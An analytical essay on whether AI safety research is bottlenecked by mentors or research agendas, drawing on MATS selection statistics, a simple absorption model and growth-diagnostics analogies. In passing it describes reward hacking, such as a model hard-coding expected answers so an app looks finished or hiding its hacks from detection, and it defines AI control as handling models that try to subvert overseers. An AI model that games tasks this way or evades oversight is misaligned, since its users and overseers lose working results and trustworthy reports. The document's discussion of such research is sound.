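# Telling a shortage of research agendas from a shortage of mentors in AI safety

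## Research agendas, mentors and the question of which is scarce

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as experiments on when and why a model deceives its users, and some concerns policy, such as which rules companies and governments should adopt. Far more people want to do this work than find a place in it. Training programmes turn most applicants away, and many people retrain for the field and then fail to get a job.

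Programme organisers and researchers disagree about the cause. Some think too few experienced researchers have time to supervise newcomers, while others think too few lines of research are clear and tractable enough to give newcomers useful work. Both could be partly right, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide what to fund next.

### Terms

A *research agenda* is a stated problem with an approach to solving it and a supply of projects that follow. An agenda is *legible* if a newcomer can read it, pick a project and tell afterwards whether the project succeeded. A *mentor* is an experienced researcher who supervises a junior's project over weeks or months. A *junior* is someone with technical or policy skill who has not yet led AI safety research, whether an undergraduate or an engineer with ten years in industry. A *fellowship* is a fixed-term programme that places juniors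 with mentors, such as those run by MATS, SPAR and Pivotal. *Absorption* means turning an interested junior into someone who does useful safety research; a fellowship place alone does not count.

The *binding constraint* on absorption is the input that would raise absorption if it alone increased. Suppose a field has ten mentors who can each supervise two juniors, and its agendas contain forty projects worth doing. An eleventh mentor would let two more juniors start, while a new agenda would let in none. Now suppose the same ten mentors have only fifteen worthwhile projects among them. Five places either stay empty or go to juniors doing work that nobody needs, and an eleventh mentor with no new ideas wouldn't help. *Mentor scarcity* is the claim that the field resembles the first case, and *agenda scarcity* is the claim that it resembles the second.

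### What a junior gets from an agenda and from a mentor

Reward hacking is a convenient example. A model that reward hacks does whatever makes a task look finished. If someone asks for an app, it might write the expected answers into the code so that the app seems to work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes one attempt to reduce this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. During training, researchers tell the model that reward hacking is fine and that only technical completion matters. After training, they tell it the opposite. They hope that a model that hacks with permission doesn't learn to disobey, so that training reinforces less of the unwanted behaviour. Karnofsky says the method apparently works to some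 extent.

A junior researcher who can program could start from that paragraph. It contains a question (does permission during training lower the rate of hacking later?), a method (say, training one copy of a model with the permission and one without), and a test of success (counting the hacks each copy commits under ordinary instructions).

If the count then comes back lower, the written description doesn't cover what to do next. Karnofsky notes that the model may only have become better at avoiding detection, although he thinks today's models are flaky enough for researchers to put some bounds on that. The junior could build tests for concealed hacks, repeat the experiment on a stronger model, or write up the result and move on, and a bad choice can waste a month. A mentor makes the choice or teaches the junior how to make it. Ryan Kidd, who has seen much of this firsthand as co-executive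 director of MATS, lists other benefits of supervision in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023): quick and good feedback, fewer predictable mistakes, and access to knowledge that experienced researchers have never written down.

The mentor also vouches for the junior afterwards. According to MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which John Teichman wrote after interviewing employers and funders in late 2025, hiring managers put little weight on ordinary academic references, because professors praise every student. They put a lot of weight on a calibrated judgement from a safety researcher they already know, which a published agenda can't provide.

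The same person often provides both the research agenda and the mentoring. MATS organises its places into *streams*, each made up of a mentor or small group of mentors and the research topic they offer. Adding a stream adds supervision and projects at the same time, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two allowed MATS to take more juniors.

### How a fellowship works

MATS, the largest fellowship of this kind, had about 446 alumni when Kidd described how it works in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS selects mentors first, and in doing so it also selects research agendas. A committee of experts rates the researchers who have offered to supervise. MATS then adjusts the list with minimum requirements and some picks for diversity, partly because it suspects the committee is biased. The committee has tended to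 rate governance researchers lower, and as a result MATS has many more technical mentors.

In practice, MATS requires applicants to have some research output already. The fellows' median age is 27, about a fifth have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% hold a doctorate. The summer programme runs from June to August. Each fellow has a mentor for the research itself, and MATS also employs research managers, who support the fellow and keep the project on track so that the mentor does not have to. A successful fellow leaves with a paper and a reference. Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

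MATS sorts the people employers want into three types, whose names recur throughout the debate. *Iterators* advance existing agendas by running experiments. *Connectors* create new agendas, usually by turning a theoretical worry about AI into something others can test. *Amplifiers* manage and support research, so that a team can grow without its senior people losing track of it.

### The case for mentor scarcity

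MATS attributes the field's limited intake mainly to a lack of senior people who can supervise. Even when an organisation has the money to hire, each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, in practice those who are already senior, and promising juniors can get the experience they need to become senior only through a fellowship. MATS adds that AI tools are making this worse by raising the standard a new hire has to meet, because experienced engineers notice and correct a coding assistant's bad designs, whereas juniors often accept them.

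Kidd gives the same account from the hiring side on The Cognitive Revolution. Teams have money and want to grow, he says, but for each candidate they ask whether the person is good enough to justify the extra management. Some managers at OpenAI have ten to twenty people reporting to them, and he had heard of one on Anthropic's alignment science team with eighteen. Advisers at 80,000 Hours, answering questions from readers, have likewise called the lack of mentorship a frustrating bottleneck that lowers the value of trying to enter technical safety work. But they said the bottleneck is much less severe for people who come in through academia or software engineering, or who work on governance.

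MATS's account has exceptions. Some large organisations had room to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount rules. And although employers mostly ask for iterators, MATS thinks that producing people who set agendas may do more for the field than producing more people to work on existing ones, a view that supporters of agenda scarcity could share.

Kidd's 2023 memo is even harder to place on one side, because the shortage it describes is of both mentors and agendas. Kidd argued that the field was short of "research leads", people who have their own threat model (an account of how AI might cause a catastrophe) and a plan for preventing that catastrophe, and who can direct others. Part of his evidence was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had frozen hiring for a long time and then took on five people immediately after one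 new lead arrived. That lead presumably brought a research agenda as well as the capacity to supervise work on it.

### The case for agenda scarcity

The plainest first-person account of lacking a research agenda comes from MIRI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A later MIRI strategy update quotes him as saying they were "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". MIRI had senior researchers at the time, but its leaders lacked a direction they believed in, and more supervision would not have given them one. In a later survey of other people's proposals, Soares found promise in a few but argued that the field was neglecting what he considers the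 hard part of the problem, which is that an AI's good behaviour may fail to carry over when its abilities suddenly generalise.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued more generally in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that the field needs people who bring new ways of framing the problem, because "we're pretty sure the current frames/approaches/models/paradigms/etc aren't enough". He reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, the main grantmaker for such work, complained of having too few good projects to fund. He also described a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, of how applicants succeed. Some write an application that shows a real research strategy, but this is rare. The others need a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same understanding. On this account, a good reference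 can substitute for a clear plan, so a junior researcher without a mentor has to be unusually good at producing the plan.

Three years later, Wentworth (2024) offered a theory of why better agendas fail to take hold. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two hypothetical newcomers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people's other sources of information are unreliable. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has no traction and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that when this repeats across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling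 the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) makes the related claim that the most important problems tend to be illegible and so attract less funding and mentorship.

These writers complain that the available projects do not bear on the danger, not that juniors would have nothing to do. The dispute over whether agendas are scarce is therefore partly about what counts as useful work. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he condemns is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, because they can make a start on the hard problems, and he doubts that any training programme can substitute for years of technical study. If he is right, the field lacks people with those skills, and neither more mentors nor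 more written agendas would supply them quickly.

### The reply that there is plenty to work on

In response to the objection that the field lacks good ideas, Kidd says he thinks many existing agendas can absorb more people and are worth the effort. His examples include AI control (getting safe work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers), scalable oversight (checking the work of systems more capable than the people checking), mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a model performs inside), AI governance, unlearning, cooperative AI and the safety of models that anyone can download. If ideas were the bottleneck, he says, the right response would be to try many approaches through bounties, contests, incubators for new agendas, and outreach to the clever people outside the field, who vastly outnumber those inside it.

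Kidd admits that his argument has less support than he would like and that he has a conflict of interest, since he builds the kind of organisation he wants people to fund. His argument also has a gap, because a list of topics shows that there is work to do, but not that a junior researcher could choose a project from it without help. In 2023 Kidd wrote that much of the alignment research ready to start was "dual-use", meaning that it might also speed up dangerous capabilities, and that deciding what to pursue took careful judgement about the trade-offs.

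In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky recalls that in about 2016 people who wanted to help could theorise, raise awareness or build a community, and they rarely found out whether any of it worked. He ended a series of essays on the importance of AI with a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to recommend. He now lists 39 projects as "well-scoped object-level work", including training deceptive models to study deception and building classifiers that block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. He used to expect little from alignment research, but now says "we should just shovel people into it, shovel money into it".

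This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can find a clear project, and it makes the statements from 2020 and 2021, which predate today's models, look dated. It is weaker evidence that agendas are no longer the binding constraint. Karnofsky describes the new kind of work as having a goal, a boss and an organisation behind it, so the people he has in mind already have supervision. He also works at a frontier company, where his wife is a co-founder and president, and he warns that he no longer sees the whole field. Soares and Wentworth could accept that all 39 projects are well scoped and still deny that they address the hard part.

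### What turns on the answer

People have been asking for years which shortage money should relieve. *How to turn money into AI safety?* opened by listing talent, training, vetting, research programmes and research groups as candidates. The answer can change quickly. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth reported, mostly from word of mouth, that within a month or two grantmakers had gone from struggling to find promising researchers and projects to having more than they could fund.

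A funder who believes mentors are scarce should pay senior researchers to supervise, and hire research managers to take over the parts of supervision that don't need a senior researcher. Kidd favours hiring research managers. In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of building the field. Paying senior researchers to supervise also takes time from their own research, a loss that a budget doesn't show.

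A funder who believes agendas are scarce should pay people to find new directions and write them up as problems others can work on. That could mean grants to independent researchers without supervisors, an incubator, or a prize for a good problem statement. The risk is in judging the results. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?* thought that backing many small and varied attempts made sense, but warned that large sums without a clear target would reward people for impressing grantmakers.

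Supporting a new research lead should help whether agendas or mentors are scarce, since a lead brings a research agenda and can supervise others working on it. Unfortunately, leads are also the hardest of these to obtain with funding. Kidd points out that bootcamps can train research engineers in large numbers because they need only machine-learning tutors, who are abundant, rather than alignment researchers, who are scarcer.

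## What each shortage would predict

A shortage of mentors and a shortage of research agendas would both explain why capable people fail to get into the field, so the number of people left out can't show which diagnosis is right. A more useful test is how many more people the field takes in when it gains only mentors or only agendas and nothing else changes. A very simple model is enough to work out what each diagnosis predicts.

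### A simple model

Suppose that a junior does useful work only with a mentor who has time, a worthwhile project, and money to live on. Let *T* be the number of capable juniors, *M* the number of mentors, and *m* the number of juniors each mentor can supervise. Let *K* be the number of agendas, *p* the number of useful places on each agenda, and *F* the number of places that funders will pay for. Then

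absorption = min(*T*, *mM*, *pK*, *F*)

The formula takes the smallest of the four numbers because a surplus of one input can't make up for a lack of another.

In an invented example, a field has 300 capable juniors and funding for 250 of them. It has 100 mentors who can each supervise 1.5 juniors, for a total of 150, and 40 agendas that each have useful work for 10 juniors, for a total of 400. The field can therefore absorb only 150 juniors, and mentors are the binding constraint. An extra mentor would make room for 1.5 more juniors, but an extra agenda would make room for none, because nobody has time to supervise the people who would work on it.

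The table below changes one input at a time and keeps each change in place for the next row.

| Change | Capable juniors (*T*) | Supervised places (*mM*) | Useful projects (*pK*) | Funded places (*F*) | Absorption | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 150 | 400 | 250 | 150 | Mentors |
| Useful places per agenda fall from 10 to 3 | 300 | 150 | 120 | 250 | 120 | Agendas |
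| Agendas rise from 40 to 100 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 150 | Mentors |
| Mentors rise from 100 to 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 250 | 250 | Funding |

The number of useful places can fall from 10 to 3 just because someone takes a stricter view of which projects are useful, as Wentworth does in *The Field of AI Alignment*, even if nobody leaves the field or abandons a project.

In the last row, the 100 new mentors have time for 150 more juniors, but the money runs out after 100 start. *How to turn money into AI safety?* describes a similar sequence. If someone fixed the shortage of training, the newly trained people would find few organisations to join, and those organisations could grow only as fast as trusted staff could supervise new hires.

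### How economists look for a binding constraint

Development economists face the same problem with poor countries, which usually lack many things at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed that governments look for the one constraint whose easing would raise growth most, and warned that it may not be the most obvious one. For instance, a very high tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters in a country where few people want to invest.

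Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved and invested little in the 1990s. A shortage of savings could explain slow growth in either country, but if savings were the binding constraint, borrowers should have been paying high interest rates. Brazil's real overnight rate was above 30% in 1998, and its economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it wasn't. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks were lending spare money to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely moved. The researchers concluded that El Salvador lacked investments worth making.

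Having few mentors doesn't show that mentors are the binding constraint, and the same is true of agendas. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani make a related argument about workers, that one input can't be judged without looking at the others it works with. Many developing countries, for example, have educated young people without jobs, which can happen when skills are plentiful and something else is missing.

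Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the general rule: "If story A is correct, signals x, y, z must be present". He looks for those signals in prices and in what happens after an outside shock, such as the rise in remittances to El Salvador. Prices are less helpful in AI safety because juniors don't usually buy supervision and there is hardly a market in research questions. Salaries for senior researchers are an imperfect substitute, since they also reflect what AI companies will pay for work unrelated to mentoring. Most of the useful predictions are therefore about what happens when supply changes.

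Rodrik also compares activities that depend heavily on the input suspected to be scarce with activities that don't. If mentors are scarce, work that needs little supervision, such as running an established test on a new model, should take in newcomers more easily than work that needs a lot. If agendas are scarce, the subfields with the longest lists of open projects should take in the most newcomers, even where each project needs close supervision.

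### The predictions

The predictions follow from the formula. When *mM* is the smallest term, one more mentor raises absorption by *m*, and one more agenda doesn't change it. When *pK* is the smallest, one more agenda raises absorption by up to *p*, and one more mentor doesn't change it. The table applies this to observable events. "No" in the last column means that both diagnoses predict the same thing, so the observation can't distinguish between them.

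| Event or observation | If mentors are scarce | If agendas are scarce | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor joins an existing agenda and brings no new projects | About *m* more juniors do useful work | No change; more mentors share the same projects | Yes |
| Research managers take over part of each mentor's load | Each mentor takes more juniors, and absorption rises | No change | Yes |
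| Someone publishes an agenda and no mentor comes with it | No change; the projects stay unclaimed or stall | Up to *p* more juniors do useful work | Yes |
| A junior gets a question and has to find a supervisor | Usually finds nobody with time | Usually finds one and does useful work | Yes |
| A junior gets a supervisor and has to find a question | Usually finds one and does useful work | Usually ends up on work of little value | Yes |
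| A mentor arrives with a new agenda | Absorption rises | Absorption rises | No |
| Programmes reject many capable applicants | Expected | Expected | No |
| Juniors with mentors do better than juniors without | Expected | Expected, since mentors also supply questions | No |
| Employers prefer people who can set their own direction | Expected, since they need little supervision | Expected, since they bring projects | No |
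| Every mentor has a full set of juniors | Expected | Possible, if some of the juniors do work of little value | No |

In the model, every junior needs both a question and a supervisor, whichever is scarce, so a junior who is given only one and can't look for the other makes no progress under either diagnosis. The rows about giving a junior only one therefore distinguish the diagnoses only if the junior can look for the other, because the diagnoses differ in how easy it is to find. A junior with a good question should find a supervisor if agendas are scarce, since some mentors then have time to spare, but gets turned down if mentors are scarce.

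A study that gave juniors research questions but prevented them from seeking supervision would test whether supervision is necessary. It could find that supervision matters enormously even in a field with plenty of spare mentors. Similarly, a study could show that nobody does good work without a clear question, even in a field with hundreds of clear questions going unused.

MATS attributes the preference for people who can set their own direction to the shortage of supervisors, but an organisation with plenty of managers and no good projects would also want such people. To tell the two shortages apart, one would have to see whether an organisation chooses independence or ideas when it can't have both, for example when choosing between a reliable engineer who needs no supervision but has no ideas and a junior with a very good idea who needs a lot of help.

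Full programmes are weak evidence against a shortage of agendas. Fellowships have budgets and start dates, and a mentor who has agreed to take two fellows will usually find something for them to do. If agendas are scarce, the shortage may show up only later, in papers that nobody builds on. Noticing it requires judging the quality of the work, so people who disagree about which work is useful will also disagree about whether agendas are scarce.

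Acting on the wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Rodrik notes that when a country is short of savings, reforms that encourage investment raise interest rates further. In AI safety, publishing attractive agendas when mentors are scarce could draw in more juniors to compete for the same few mentors. Paying researchers to mentor when agendas are scarce would take them away from research that might have produced new agendas.

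### Mentors bring their agendas with them

Every row marked "Yes" requires one input to change while the other stays fixed. In practice, *M* and *K* usually change together, both in new organisations and in MATS streams. MATS said in a reply to a comment on its interview study that most organisations begin with one connector who has a new agenda, which everyone else iterates on.

The model shows how much information this destroys. Suppose each mentor brings *k* agendas, so that *K* = *kM*. The formula becomes

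absorption = min(*T*, *M* × min(*m*, *pk*), *F*)

As long as there are juniors and money to spare, the number of juniors the field absorbs rises in proportion to the number of mentors, whichever shortage is real. Suppose 100 mentors, with one agenda each, supervise 150 juniors (the numbers are again invented). On average, each mentor might have time for 1.5 juniors and enough projects for ten, or time for four juniors but only 1.5 useful projects. If the field doubles the number of mentors, it absorbs 300 juniors in either case.

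Telling the cases apart requires knowing why each mentor stopped at that number. Charlie Steiner, who wrote *How to turn money into AI safety?*, gave a reason in the comments under his essay. He had experimental questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he lacked the time to test, and thought he could supervise about one person's worth of work on them. A shortage of mentors would predict this. He added that he couldn't lay out a cohesive long-term vision for other people to follow, although he thought spare ideas were enough for training someone. If a research agenda has to be more than a few spare questions, he lacked an agenda as well as time.

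Steiner was replying to a commenter who thought organisations take on few people because they don't understand the problem well enough to split it into pieces people can work on in parallel. If that's right, *m* is low because the agenda is poor. A senior researcher who has to work out each junior's next step from scratch will truthfully say they have no time for another. An interviewer would record this as a shortage of mentors, but a better agenda might fix the shortage.

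Sometimes the supply of mentoring changes without a matching change in the supply of agendas. A research manager adds supervision without adding a topic. A second senior researcher may join an agenda someone else started, or a mentor may take a job elsewhere and leave a list of unfinished projects. These cases are more informative than a rise in the total number of streams, though each has a weakness. Senior researchers, for example, probably prefer to join agendas that were already going well. Only assigning mentors and agendas at random would remove that problem altogether.

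### Where the model is too simple

*m* is fixed in the model, but a good agenda can reduce the supervision a junior needs. If the projects come with clear instructions, working code and known results to check against, a mentor who could take 1.5 juniors might take three. In the starting example, that would raise the number of supervised places from 150 to 300 without any new mentors, and absorption would rise from 150 to 250, the limit set by funding. Someone who saw only the result could conclude that agendas had been scarce, when the improved agendas had raised absorption by saving mentors' time.

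In *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* (2023), Lawrence Chan thought few graduates of junior programmes got full-time research jobs, mainly because of a lack of mentors and research managers. He said a lack of concrete projects that young researchers could work on independently made the problem worse. On his account, written projects are valuable partly because they let people start without a mentor, a possibility the formula above rules out. He also credited lists of concrete project ideas, along with introductory material, for much of the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. That popularity doesn't necessarily mean more absorption, since a list can attract people who never finish anything useful.

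Mentoring also produces agendas over time. Chan was reluctant to encourage newcomers to write research agendas, because many do so without knowing the subject well enough. He guessed that they would first need to have done at least one conference-quality project and an academic review of a related area. Many juniors would need a mentor to get that far. Kidd argued in his 2023 memo that good mentorship and a cohort of peers are the best way to develop new research leads, and that MATS fellows had already made useful criticisms of their mentors' agendas.

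The measured effect of adding mentors therefore depends on when someone measures it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one in thirty supervised juniors later starts an agenda with ten useful places. A field that supervises 150 juniors this year would gain five agendas and fifty places, perhaps three years from now. If agendas are scarce today, extra mentors will appear to achieve nothing at the end of the summer but may look like a good investment later. New agendas can also ease a later shortage of mentors, because a junior who finishes a project on a clear agenda may go on to mentor others on it. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has less reason to count these delayed effects.

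Subfields complicate the model further, because mentors can't move freely between them. An expert in interpretability may be no help to someone studying AI treaties. Applying the formula to each subfield and adding up the results is more accurate, and the total can be very different from the result of applying it to the pooled numbers. The following split of a hypothetical field is an example.

| | Mentors | Supervised places | Useful projects | Absorption |
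|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Theory | 60 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Pooled, as if mentors could move | 100 | 150 | 220 | 150 |

The field absorbs 80 juniors, although the pooled row suggests that it absorbs 150 and that mentors are the limit. Interpretability is short of mentors but theory is short of agendas, so an extra theory mentor would not help the field absorb more juniors. Santos and Hani call the equivalent problem in a labour market a misallocation of skills, where the skills exist but the firms that need them can't get them. Kidd and Wentworth may disagree partly because they have different subfields in mind. Most of the agendas Kidd lists as able to absorb people are experimental or concern policy, whereas Wentworth cares most about theoretical problems that few people know how to start on.

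### Other explanations

Mentors and agendas might both be plentiful while something else is scarce. In that case, neither an extra mentor nor an extra agenda would raise absorption, and a test of only one of them would mislead. If the shortage were of money, for instance, finding that more mentors made no difference would wrongly suggest that agendas were scarce.

The field may have *too few strong candidates*, which would make *T* the smallest term. Programmes would then compete for the same few applicants and leave some places empty while rejecting many others. If they accepted weaker candidates, those juniors would struggle even with a good mentor and a clear project. Better training, or recruitment from outside the field, would raise absorption. Chan allowed for something like this when he wrote that the most capable and motivated young researchers might be doing fine.

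But the number of capable juniors depends on how much supervision is available. Someone who would do well with three hours of supervision a week but fail with one counts as capable only where mentors have enough time. If employers are selective because supervision is scarce, as MATS reports, an apparent lack of strong candidates may be a symptom of a lack of mentors. Programmes could check by giving generous supervision to applicants they had narrowly rejected. If those applicants did well, the field already had enough capable people.

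If *too little money* is the problem, some juniors should already have a willing mentor and an agreed project and lack only a grant. They would start soon after the money arrived, and absorption would rise and fall with funders' budgets. If money isn't the problem, a larger budget would help as little as the extra savings did in El Salvador. In 2023, Chan described two different shortages in AI safety funding. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of donations. Open Philanthropy had a large endowment but only one person evaluating grants for technical AI safety, so it needed staff more than money. A junior whose application was unsuccessful would have had trouble telling which shortage was the cause.

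There may also be *too few jobs or organisations*. The formula has no term for this, because it treats a funded place with a mentor as the end of the process. Most fellows need an employer or another grant after the fellowship if they are to keep doing research. Adding a number *J* for longer-term positions gives

absorption = min(*T*, *mM*, *pK*, *F*, *J*)

When *J* is smallest, fellows finish good projects and collect good references but then fail to find work. Adding mentors to fellowships would produce more graduates but no more long-term researchers. We can tell a shortage of jobs from a shortage of mentors by how long the people who need the least supervision wait for work. Employers should hire them quickly if mentors are scarce, since they take up little senior time, but even they will wait if jobs are scarce.

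The lack of organisations needs a separate explanation. *How to turn money into AI safety?* argues that funders can't easily judge a new group, so they rely on the founders' credentials and past work. New organisations then appear mostly when established researchers leave to start them, so a shortage of organisations may result from a shortage of senior people. Steiner didn't think a shortage of agendas was the cause. He noted that established institutes such as MIRI already had people working on many different things, and argued that a single vision matters mainly when a problem divides neatly into parts, as engineering problems often do. If he is right, an experienced researcher could found a useful group with a few good questions and enough time to supervise.

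## Reading applicant-to-mentor ratios

The number of applicants per mentor is the easiest evidence to collect about a shortage of mentors. Fellowships often publish how many applicants and mentors they have, and when 22 people apply for every mentor, it is natural to conclude that the field needs more mentors.

In the model, mentors can be the binding constraint only if there are more capable juniors per mentor than a mentor can supervise (*T*/*M* > *m*). The number of applicants is larger than *T* because many applicants aren't ready. With 22 applicants and 1.2 places per mentor, there are more capable applicants than places if more than about one applicant in eighteen is capable, which seems likely. But this would show only that the programme has enough capable juniors, since a lack of money or worthwhile projects might still limit the number of places.

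### MATS's summer 2026 cohort

The most detailed figures come from MATS's summer 2026 selection. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Automated scoring of research, technical and soft skills then cut the pool to a size that streams could review, and the remaining applicants applied to particular streams. Each stream tested or interviewed some of its applicants and ranked those it was willing to take. The table's applicant counts come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and its fellow and mentor counts come from MATS's *Summer 2026*.

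| Stage | People | Per mentor (100 mentors) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 22.0 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 19.9 |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 8.0 |
| Got a work test or interview from a stream | 519 | 5.2 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 1.9 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 1.3 |
| Places in the programme | 120 | 1.2 |

About 22 people applied for each mentor, but the streams ranked fewer than two applicants per mentor. The other 63 people on the ranked lists went onto a waitlist.

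These figures call for some caution. They come from a set of 31 analyses dated May 2026, and the overview, MATS (2026), names no author. MATS's own programme page confirms the 120 fellows and 100 mentors but not the number of applicants.

The analyses also give different counts of how many people reached stream review. The figure of 804 counts people by the furthest stage they reached. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* instead counts everyone who listed any streams to apply to, and gets 1,059, as does MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Neither explains the extra 255 people. Streams ranked 23.5% of reviewed applicants on the smaller count and 17.8% on the larger one, but the commentary beside the table of stages puts the share at about 30%, which matches neither. The number of people ranked is 189 either way, so the figure of 1.9 per mentor doesn't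 change.

### What ranked applicants per mentor measures

The number of applicants ranked is more informative than the total number of applicants because it reflects the judgement of the researchers who would supervise them. Everyone a stream ranked received an offer or a place on the waitlist, and MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts both groups as having passed the mentors' bar. So 1.9 is a rough estimate of how many acceptable juniors MATS found per mentor.

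A ranked list probably underestimates how many applicants would do well, because its length depends on how many places the stream has. A stream with two places needs only two names and a few reserves, even if forty applicants would do well. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* announced in advance that about 32 candidates would enter a five-week online trial and that about 8 would join Nanda's stream in person. Stronger applicants would have made his choice harder without changing the number he took.

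Results by research area suggest that other streams behave similarly. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams, excluding Nanda's because he selects fellows separately.

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Ranked | Applicants per stream | Ranked per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 76 | 5.1 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 60 | 64 | 5.5 |
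| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 48 | 4.5 |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 | 71 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had 57% more applicants per stream than control and oversight, but its streams ranked only 13% more people each. If streams ranked everyone above a fixed standard, and the applicants were equally good, the difference in people ranked should have been much larger. Streams in the three big areas each ranked about five people. The comparison is rough because streams vary in size and one person can appear under several areas. Security had only two streams, too few to support any conclusion.

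If MATS had found another hundred similar mentors, those mentors would probably have ranked about 189 more people from the same applicant pool. The number of ranked applicants per mentor would have stayed near 1.9, so an observer might have concluded that the additional mentors did nothing to relieve the shortage.

The earlier filters also remove some capable people. Automated scoring removed 1,187 applicants, about 60% of those who had passed the first screen, and streams had little chance to rank people they never reviewed. MATS gave a second chance to 14 people it would otherwise have removed, because they had scored in the top 10% on CodeSignal, a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the ordinary way. Another 14 applicants had failed the automated scoring but were former trainees of Nanda's, and eight of them ended up on a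 ranked list, possibly through his own process. These groups are too small and unusual for their success rates to be applied to all 1,187, but the scoring clearly missed some people whom mentors wanted.

Even the mentors' choices are an uncertain guide to who will do well. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to those ratings. These relationships are weak partly because only people who did well in selection were rated, and differences among them are small. Still, applicants just below the cut-off may well have been about as good as those just above it.

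### Comparing tracks

Applicants to MATS first choose broad *tracks*, such as theory or policy, and then apply to streams within them. If one track had far more acceptable applicants than places, that would be a good reason to add mentors there.

| Track | Applied | Ranked | Offers | Ranked but waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 27% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 52% |
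| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 43% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 57% |

The table describes applicants' interests better than it describes the shortage in each subfield, because MATS counts a person in every track they chose, whichever stream ranked them. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 track choices. Someone who chose both theory and empirical and was then waitlisted by an interpretability stream counts towards the theory waitlist, even if no theory mentor considered them. So although more than half of theory's ranked applicants ended up on the waitlist, this may not mean that the track has a surplus of juniors.

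Mentors in different tracks also take different numbers of fellows. MATS reported that in winter 2024–25, seven interpretability mentors had 18 fellows between them, or 2.6 each, while six governance mentors had eight, or 1.3 each. If both tracks had 20 applicants per mentor, a governance applicant would be about half as likely to get a place.

### How the ratio has changed

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. The ratio of applicants to mentors changed much less, so the acceptance rate alone could exaggerate how quickly a shortage of mentors worsened. Application numbers from summer 2024 onwards come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the numbers of fellows and mentors come from its programme pages and reports, including *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*.

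| Cohort | Completed applications | Mentors | Fellows | Applications per mentor | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 | 7 | 31 | 13 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 23 | 63 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | | | | |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | 38 | 77 | 23 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 57 | 98 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | | | | |
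| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 100 | 120 | 22 | 1.2 |

The figure of 94 for summer 2022 is an estimate from the 31 fellows and the 33% acceptance rate. The 2,210 for summer 2026 includes seven duplicates, so the count of people is 2,203.

The acceptance rate equals fellows per mentor divided by applications per mentor. Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, it fell by a factor of about 6. Applications per mentor rose by a factor of about 1.7, while fellows per mentor fell by a factor of 3.7. Most of the fall in the acceptance rate therefore came from mentors taking fewer fellows each, and the rest came from applications growing faster than the number of mentors.

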